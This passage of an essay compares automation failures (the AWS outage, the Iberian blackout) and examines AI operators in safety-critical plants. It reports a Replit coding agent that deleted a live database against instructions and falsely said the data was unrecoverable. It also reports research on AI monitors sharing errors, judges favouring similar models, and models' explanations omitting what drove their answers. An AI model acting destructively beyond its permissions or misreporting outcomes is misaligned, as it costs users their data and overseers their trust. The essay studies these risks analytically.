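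AWS did not estimate the cost of the failure in its summary. *AWS Outage*, from heise online, reports that the failure took down the messaging service Signal for hours. Many other companies rely on the same region.

A faster diagnosis would probably have made the failure much smaller without preventing it. The servers lost their connections gradually over two and a half hours, so if an AI had repaired the addresses within ten minutes, most servers might still have been connected and the later stages might not have happened. To prevent the first stage, someone or some program would have had to find the flaw in the Enactor beforehand. A search that varied the timing of delays could in principle have found it.

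Afterwards AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also said it would limit how much capacity its automatic safeguard can remove at one time. Its engineers evidently decided to keep automation but restrict its speed, like the limit on corrections in the tank example.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the outage affected nearly 60 million people. Power returned to Portugal at 12:22 a.m. and to Spain at 4:00 a.m., about 12 and 16 hours later, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* notes that the outage may have caused at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, some from candle fires or generator fumes.

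In *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. The panel calls it the first of its kind because the voltage was too high. Most large blackouts begin with overloaded lines.

Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing any work. Too much of it pushes the voltage up. Lightly loaded lines produce it, and generators and devices called shunt reactors (unrelated to nuclear reactors) can absorb it. Grid operators keep production and absorption in balance.

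The balance was poor in Spain. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage changed. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Power also swung back and forth between regions that morning. Operators damped these oscillations with agreed measures that raised the voltage by leaving some lines more lightly loaded. They had also disconnected shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Operators in Spain switch these reactors by hand, and only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32.

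ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides for its press briefing, gives the order of the disconnections.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnect in Granada, after a transformer trips |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar generation disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnect in five provinces |
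| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

Power plants disconnect automatically if the voltage gets high enough to damage their equipment. But a plant that disconnects also stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for the others. Spain allowed its high-voltage grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. POWER reports that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

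A toy example shows why the thin margin mattered. Suppose the grid is at 434 kilovolts, and five plants will disconnect at 435, 436, 437, 438 and 439. Each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kilovolts. If another plant disconnects for an unrelated reason, the voltage rises to 435.5 and the first of the five disconnects. The voltage is then 437, so two more disconnect. That raises it to 440, and the last two disconnect. If all five had stayed connected up to 441, the voltage would have stopped at 435.5.

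The three groups in the table add up to 2,010 megawatts, about 8 percent of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Digital Substation says Spain lost, and the rest was lost in the cascade. Voltage stayed more than 10 percent above its normal value for 16 seconds. The European rules for classifying incidents require more than 30 seconds for a voltage violation, according to the part of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

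As generation disappeared, the grid's frequency fell, and another automatic defense disconnected pumps and customers to balance supply and demand. This works well in an ordinary shortage, but here it could not stop the collapse because the problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers leaves the lines even more lightly loaded. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) says that such schemes can sometimes make high voltage worse.

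Much of the protection worked as its owners had designed it to, which makes this the closest of the cases to Perrow's idea of a normal accident. But some of it was set wrong. The panel found that some plants disconnected below the required voltage or without the time delay that would have let a brief spike pass, and Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules. Correct settings might have interrupted the cascade.

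No operator could have diagnosed the cascade and acted in the 24 seconds between the first and last events in the table, whereas operators had about an hour in the 2003 North American blackout. Operators in Spain had much more time to act earlier that morning. *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that Spain's deputy prime minister said earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return. According to pv magazine, operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were absorbing. Operators at Three Mile Island similarly lacked a measurement of the relief valve's position. With a live measurement of the reactive power gap, an AI might have warned Spain's operators hours ahead.

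EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. It noted that the programs that check a grid's security typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, so quick switching can change the grid before the next results are ready. It also noted that Spain makes little use of automatic switching for its shunt reactors. Simple automatic switching, without AI, could have connected more of the unused 42 percent while the voltage was climbing.

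Iberdrola and Endesa, the two Spanish electricity companies that paid for EPRI's review, own power stations, so they had reason to want attention on the grid operator. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had the opposite interest and described cumulative circumstances far beyond the single loss that a grid is run to survive. The ENTSO-E panel seems the most neutral source because two experts from unaffected countries led it, but it also included members from Red Eléctrica and avoided assigning liability.

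### AI agents with access to live systems

All the automatic systems in these accidents followed fixed rules. Since 2025 some companies have also let language-model agents change live software, and the public record of the results is short.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also told him that the data could not be recovered, but he got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

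The agent was wrong about what it was allowed to do and about whether the result was reversible. The data survived in a copy the agent had not touched. Masad's remedy, separate databases, also limits the damage whatever the agent decides. The evidence comes mainly from one customer's account and the company's response, so we cannot tell from it how often such incidents happen.

Successful repairs leave even less evidence. A company that sells a repair agent has an incentive to publish its successes, but customers don't notice an outage that ended early, and no regulator investigates it. The most reliable figures still come from tests such as *Incident-Arena*, in which the best agent failed in about a third of trials.

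### The accidents that did not happen

A collection of accident reports makes automation look more dangerous than it is. Suppose an automatic system acts 1,000 times a year, prevents ten accidents and causes one. Investigators write a long official report on the accident it caused, while the ten it prevented may get only a line in a maintenance log. For most of the 1,000 actions, nobody knows whether an accident would have happened otherwise.

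Some industries keep better records of automatic responses. US nuclear plants have to report every unplanned reactor trip, so regulators know how often the shutdown system acts, and pilots are supposed to report when they follow a collision warning. Even in these industries, the number of accidents avoided has to be estimated by modelling what would have happened otherwise.

The bias also runs in the other direction, because fast systems' small mistakes seldom become public when a person corrects them. AWS's automatic programs may have come close to the same collision of plans many times before October 2025 without anyone finding out. The cases here therefore can't give a failure rate for automation, and comparing the number of accidents with and without it would be misleading. They can show how particular designs fail, which is more useful for designing an AI operator.

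### Four features compared

The table compares the automatic responses by how much each could do, whether people could undo it, how independent it was, and whether it had a safe state to fall back on.

| Automatic response | Scope of the action | Reversible? | Independent? | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | Stops one reaction | Yes, the reactor can restart | Yes, separate sensors and logic | Reaction stopped, but the core still needs cooling |
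| Collision avoidance | Tells one crew to climb or descend | Yes | Yes, separate from air traffic control | Aircraft at different heights |
| Five-second trading pause | Stops trades in one product | Yes | Yes, separate from the traders' programs | A stopped market, for a short time |
| Fund's selling program | Sells 75,000 contracts | Mostly no | No, other programs' trading set its speed | Stop selling, but only if someone intervened |
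| Knight's router | Any number of orders | Mostly no | No separate check on the total | Stop sending orders, but nothing triggered it |
| AWS address programs | Rewrites and deletes addresses | Yes, but by hand and over hours | Separate copies that changed the same records | None that the programs could reach |
| Protection at Spanish power plants | Disconnects one plant | Yes, but slowly after a blackout | Separate devices that reacted to the same voltage | Safe for the plant, dangerous for the grid |

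The first three responses worked in these accounts, and they have all four features, though the reactor's need for cooling is a partial exception. Seven cases that became well known for different reasons cannot prove a rule, and other features, such as the quality of testing, surely matter too. Still, the pattern fits what the individual accidents suggest.

Narrow scope did not by itself make automatic responses safe. The protection on a Spanish power plant has almost as narrow a job as a reactor trip, and its owner can say exactly what it does. But dozens of plants reacted to the same rising voltage, and each reaction raised it further. The stock traders' own pauses in 2010 went wrong in the same way. Engineers therefore have to ask what happens to the system if every copy of a response acts at once, which they cannot find out by testing a single device.

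Separate pieces of equipment may not be independent if they control the same thing. AWS ran its Enactors in three different places, and they interfered with one another through the address records. The reactor trip avoids this problem because a second channel calling for a trip cannot undo or worsen what the first has done.

An AI operator does not fit this pattern easily, because a narrow scope would rule out the unusual actions that novel failures may require. An AI running a broker's router could suitably be allowed only a few reversible actions, with a separate limit like the one Knight lacked. For a power plant or a grid, someone first has to work out which state is safe for the whole system.

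## What AI adds: shared errors, opaque behaviour and new dependencies

An AI operator is one more part that can fail, and it is connected to many others. Two papers apply Perrow's theory to AI and conclude that AI will make normal accidents more likely. Neither measures the effect, but researchers have since measured how often different AI systems make the same mistake, which is an important part of it.

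### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that AI components make a system more complex and harder for its operators to understand. Giving AI a broader role should therefore lead to more normal accidents. A broader role also leaves people less time to step in when the AI's output takes effect within seconds.

Their best example comes from the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s. An adaptive controller estimates how the plant responds to its actions and uses that estimate to adjust itself. When a plant runs quietly for a long time, its readings hardly vary, so they contain little information about how it responds, and the estimate slowly becomes less accurate. Eventually the error is large enough to make the plant swing. The swings supply the missing information, the estimate improves and the plant settles down.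 Engineers called this bursting. To an operator who had never heard of it, the plant would seem to go wrong and recover for no reason.

A controller with fixed settings cannot do this, so the more sophisticated controller added a new interaction. But adaptive controllers may also have prevented accidents that fixed ones would have allowed, and the example does not show which effect was larger.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) place AI on Perrow's chart as already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems at the time fed one model's output into another. They expected coupling to tighten, and it has, as companies now connect language models to tools, live software and one another. They also stress how easy AI is to obtain. Far more people can copy a model than can build a reactor, and each copy has the same flaws.

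Their argument about complexity is weaker. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and that people cannot follow what happens inside it. But the interactions that concerned Perrow come more from what an AI reads, what it can change and who depends on it. A model with billions of parameters adds few of them if it can only light a lamp, while a simple program wired to every valve in a plant adds many.

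Their examples would not have satisfied Perrow either. In one, children ordered toys through a voice assistant without their parents realizing, a problem a designer could easily have anticipated. Another is Chernobyl, which they say unfolded much as Perrow had described, although he did not count it as a system accident.

### Why a second monitor may not help

A plant's owner who worries about an AI monitor's mistakes might install another one. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If each monitor misses a share p of faults and r is the correlation between their misses, then

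share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two monitors each miss 5 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, r is zero and 0.05² = 0.25 percent of faults get past both. If r is 0.5, the share is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 2.6 percent. Of 1,000 faults, one monitor misses 50, two independent monitors miss two or three, and two correlated monitors miss 26. Adding a correlated monitor therefore roughly halves the number of missed faults, when its buyer may have expected to cut it by a factor of 20.

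Adding more monitors of the same kind may soon stop helping. Suppose every monitor of a certain type misses the same 2.5 percent of faults, and each also misses about 2.6 percent of the rest at random. One monitor misses 5 percent of faults, two together miss about 2.6 percent, and 30 together still miss 2.5 percent. The remaining faults are likely to include the unfamiliar ones that Perrow worried about.

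Kroll and colleagues make a similar criticism of the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens on the rare occasions when the holes line up. They say it treats failures as random, whereas risk depends on how the system is built. If one company makes all the safeguards, their holes may be in the same place.

### How often language models make the same mistake

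*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five language models on 500 everyday calculations and compared which ones each model got right. The resulting correlations can be used directly in the formula. The correlation was 0.65 for the most similar pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and most of the others, it was between about 0.38 and 0.54. The table shows what such correlations would mean for two monitors that each miss 5 percent of faults.

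| Correlation between misses | Share of faults that both miss (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.38 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.65 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5 |

Even the least similar models would miss about eight times as many faults together as independent monitors would. This figure is only illustrative, because correlations between models' errors in arithmetic may not carry over to diagnosing faults in a plant.

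Models also tend to give the same wrong answer, which matters if people treat agreement as confirmation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

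Random guessing is a generous comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might fall for the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this. They used other models' answers to estimate how tempting the wrong answers to each question were, then calculated

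excess agreement = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

In a test of 38 models on ten benchmarks, most pairs still failed together more often than expected. Among the pairs whose writing shared the most patterns, the excess averaged 0.167. If the expected rate of shared mistakes were 10 percent, this would mean an observed rate of 25 percent. The excess is smaller than the raw agreement suggests, but not negligible.

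Having several models vote does not necessarily correct their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. But these models' mistakes were not independent, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

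Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Two better monitors can still miss fewer faults together, because each misses fewer on its own. For example, if two monitors each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, they both miss the same 3.7 percent. If each monitor's miss rate falls to 5 percent and the correlation rises to 0.5, they both miss the same 2.6 percent. The correlation would have to rise to more than 0.7 to cancel the improvement.

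Goel and colleagues also found that models marking other models' answers gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a much smaller model from the same family to be right 71 percent of the time, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67 percent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small model had scored 41 percent and Llama 51 percent. An AI that reviews another AI's diagnosis might approve it because both make the same mistake.

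Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models to forecast 568 events and reports that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the shared outcomes alone can make the errors correlate. Suppose two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose a forecast of 40 or 60 percent, for events that happen half the time. Their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ 0.26 = 0.96. The figure of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence on whether the models think alike.

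All these tests used questions with known answers, and none involved a plant. AI monitors in the same control room might share more errors than these models did, because they would also read the same sensors, and a stuck pressure gauge would mislead them all.

### When the safeguard causes the accident

Even a second monitor that fails independently can make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). A backup can introduce a common-mode failure. People may check less carefully because they expect somebody else to catch a mistake. And an organization that feels safer may take more risks.

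His book *The Limits of Safety* describes an example from the 1960s, when the US Air Force kept a bomber carrying nuclear weapons in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the base stopped communicating, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had only lost its connection. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed near the base. There was no nuclear explosion, but if there had been, commanders might have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack. A bomber meant to prevent false alarms could therefore have caused a far more convincing one.

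Extra risk-taking can cancel the benefit of a second monitor. Suppose a plant has 100 serious faults in some period and its single monitor misses five. The owner adds an equally reliable second monitor whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, so that the two together miss 2.6 percent of faults. Reassured, the owner runs the plant harder and the number of faults doubles. The two monitors now miss 200 × 0.026, or about five faults, as many as the single monitor missed before.

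Sagan's argument means that the benefit of a backup has to be larger than the new hazards it brings. It does not mean that backups usually do harm. Reactor trip systems, for example, rely on several channels and work well. But a second AI that shares half of the first one's mistakes offers less benefit than one whose mistakes are independent, so it is less likely to outweigh the hazards it adds.

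### Checking a model's account of itself

If the crew asks an AI monitor based on a language model to explain a diagnosis, it will produce reasons, and the crew can check whether they are true. For example, if the explanation for an open relief valve is that the pipe below it is at 285°F and the sump is filling, somebody can look at both. It is not easy to check whether the explanation is faithful, meaning whether it describes what led the model to its answer.

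An unfaithful explanation does little harm if the evidence it gives is sound and sufficient, but it is dangerous if it leaves out whatever the answer depended on. Suppose an AI at Three Mile Island had relied on a note in the shift log, which described the hot pipe as normal, to conclude that the valve was shut. If its explanation had mentioned only the lamp and the pressure, the crew would not have known to question the note.

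Researchers have tested for omissions like this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always A. This pushed the models towards choosing A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent.

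Newer models may do better, and planted hints are artificial. But many things in a control room could act as hints, such as an earlier shift's theory, a label or a supervisor's opinion. These results are a good reason not to assume that a model's explanation lists everything that influenced it.

People also give unfaithful explanations. Williams and Yampolskiy cite experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, in which one hemisphere confidently made up reasons for what the other had done. They conclude that people should be sceptical of plausible explanations from AI too. They also think an AI is easier to fix if it reports only that something has gone wrong than if it gives a misleading reason. But they describe a separate program that explained a simulated household robot's failures. Its explanations were right about 90 percent of the time and helped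 inexperienced users correct the problem. The program had a much easier job, because it only had to explain why a task had failed.

A more ambitious approach is to look inside the model instead of asking it. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, tried this with a very small version of Google's Gemma. He did it in four steps:

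1. He trained the model further on questions and answers that he had generated from documents about boiling water reactors. The full set had 1,304 pairs, and he kept a fifth of them for testing.
2. He compared the activity of each neuron, one of the model's basic computing units, in the last layer before and after this training.
3. He picked the six neurons whose activity had changed most.
4. He silenced them, first one at a time and then all together, and measured how well the model's answers still matched the reference answers.

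The score, from 0 to 1, measures how many short word sequences the two answers share. The extra training raised it from 0.027 to 0.150. Silencing single neurons mostly made little difference, and silencing all six lowered the score to 0.139. Lee takes this as evidence that engineers can trace a model's expertise to a small group of neurons they can check.

The results support a more modest conclusion. Silencing the six neurons removed 0.011 of the 0.123 gain, or about 9 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on them. The score also measures wording, and Lee acknowledges that it does not capture correctness. Some of the gain may reflect style, since the average answer shrank from 71 words to 23. A useful check would be to silence six other neurons and see whether the score falls as much.

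Lee's aim is still sensible. He explains that US rules for safety equipment require engineers to be able to trace how a system works, which they cannot yet do for a language model. But his method is far from letting a crew find out, during an emergency, why the AI reports that a valve is shut.

### Suppliers, updates, networks and power

A human crew carries its knowledge with it, but an AI operator may depend on a supplier, a network connection, a data center and electricity, each of which can fail for reasons unrelated to the plant.

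The clearest example of the risk from shared suppliers comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to a program that watches computers for signs of attack. By Microsoft's estimate, the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including some in hospitals, banks and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The affected organizations had little in common except the supplier, and the failure came from a program they had installed for protection.

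If 50 plants used the same AI model, a bad update could affect them all on the same day. Using models from two companies would help less than it seems, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also share mistakes. Staggering updates is a simple precaution, since a fault would show up in the first few plants while the rest still had the old version. An owner could also refuse updates, but would then miss corrections.

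Sharing a model also has an important advantage. If Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had used the same AI, one correction after the Davis-Besse incident could have reached both plants within days.

If engineers spend a year testing how an AI diagnoses faults and the supplier then replaces the model, some of their results may no longer apply. Nuclear plants would probably have to keep one fixed version and repeat the tests on any new version before switching to it.

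An AI's dependence on networks and power matters most if the accident itself can cut them off. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years on average, and its remotely hosted AI is unavailable 0.5 percent of the time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in 2,000 years. If losing power also cuts the connection half the time, they coincide about once in 20 years. The AI's overall availability would still be high, because these failures are rare. Running the AI on site with its own batteries would help, though the crew may need those batteries for other equipment.

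Designers can also be wrong about which systems are separate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing interacted with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a backup that does not use AI wherever operators could neither correct the AI quickly nor take the system offline. This is good advice, but it limits the savings, because the plant must pay for conventional alarms and enough trained people to run it without AI, as well as for the AI itself.

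### An AI that only watches

One could reply that an AI that cannot operate the controls adds very little coupling. If it fails, the plant keeps running as before. For AI that can act, Bianchi and colleagues similarly suggest requiring a person to confirm each action.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, doubt that advisory AI is so simple. They consider an AI that helps a crew fill a ship with liquid hydrogen. It predicts whether a leak will, within 200 seconds, become concentrated enough to burn, so the crew can act before the automatic emergency shutdown has to. Designers could add a second program to monitor the AI and a third to check its input data. An ordinary risk calculation would count these as improvements, because the AI would miss fewer leaks. They point out that the crew would also have more to understand, and would have to decide what to do if the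 AI and its monitor disagreed. Spending a minute on that decision would use almost a third of the 200 seconds. Flehmig and colleagues conclude that the extra programs could raise the overall risk.

They offer this as a qualitative example and did not measure the risk. Their case also gives the reply some support, because the emergency shutdown works whatever the AI predicts. If the AI misses a leak, the likely result is an interrupted delivery, not a fire.

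This reply is the best supported. Idaho's diagnostic program detected a small leak long before the plant's alarms would have, without touching the controls. But in other experiments, operators with an aid searched more narrowly or relied on it too much, so an AI that only monitors a plant can still affect it through the crew. The 2003 blackout shows how much this can matter, since the alarm software that failed in Ohio had no control over the power lines either.

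### Combining different methods

If similar monitors fail together, an owner could choose monitors that differ from each other. Tieman and Markou provide some support for this. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended questions, since texts that share patterns compress better together. The excess of shared mistakes fell from 0.167 in the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 in the pairs that wrote least alike. The excess was almost the same for pairs whose answers had similar and dissimilar meanings, so comparing meanings did not help.

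Choosing models this way would therefore roughly halve the excess. Tieman and Markou did not test whether combining the most different models gives better answers.

A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson gives another reason for caution. They had 27 students and graduates at two universities write separate programs to the same specification, then ran each one on a million test cases. The programs were each very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Programmers working separately had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

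Pairing two methods that work on different principles seems more promising than pairing two language models. A water balance does not learn from text, so it cannot share a mistake that a language model learned from the internet. The two would still depend on the same sensors, and using different methods can also add to the crew's false alarms. If each monitor raises 53 a year and none coincide, the crew has to deal with 106.

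### Replacing layers of alarms

AI might also simplify a system. A program that replaced the flood of alarms at Three Mile Island with one accurate description of the leak would have given the operators much less to interpret.

But reducing the number of alarms does not necessarily reduce the number of interactions in the plant. Bianchi and colleagues describe how early machine translation programs worked in separate steps, such as identifying the parts of speech and then choosing words, and engineers could check the result of each. One neural network later replaced all the steps, leaving fewer parts but no intermediate point at which to catch an error. An AI that replaced a plant's alarms could have the same weakness if the crew lost access to the individual readings.

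This reply has the least evidence, because none of these studies compares a plant before and after AI replaced its alarms. A fair comparison would have to count how often crews misunderstood the plant, not just how many alarms they saw. It would also have to include cases where the AI was mistaken, since a crew facing a hundred confusing alarms at least knows something is wrong.
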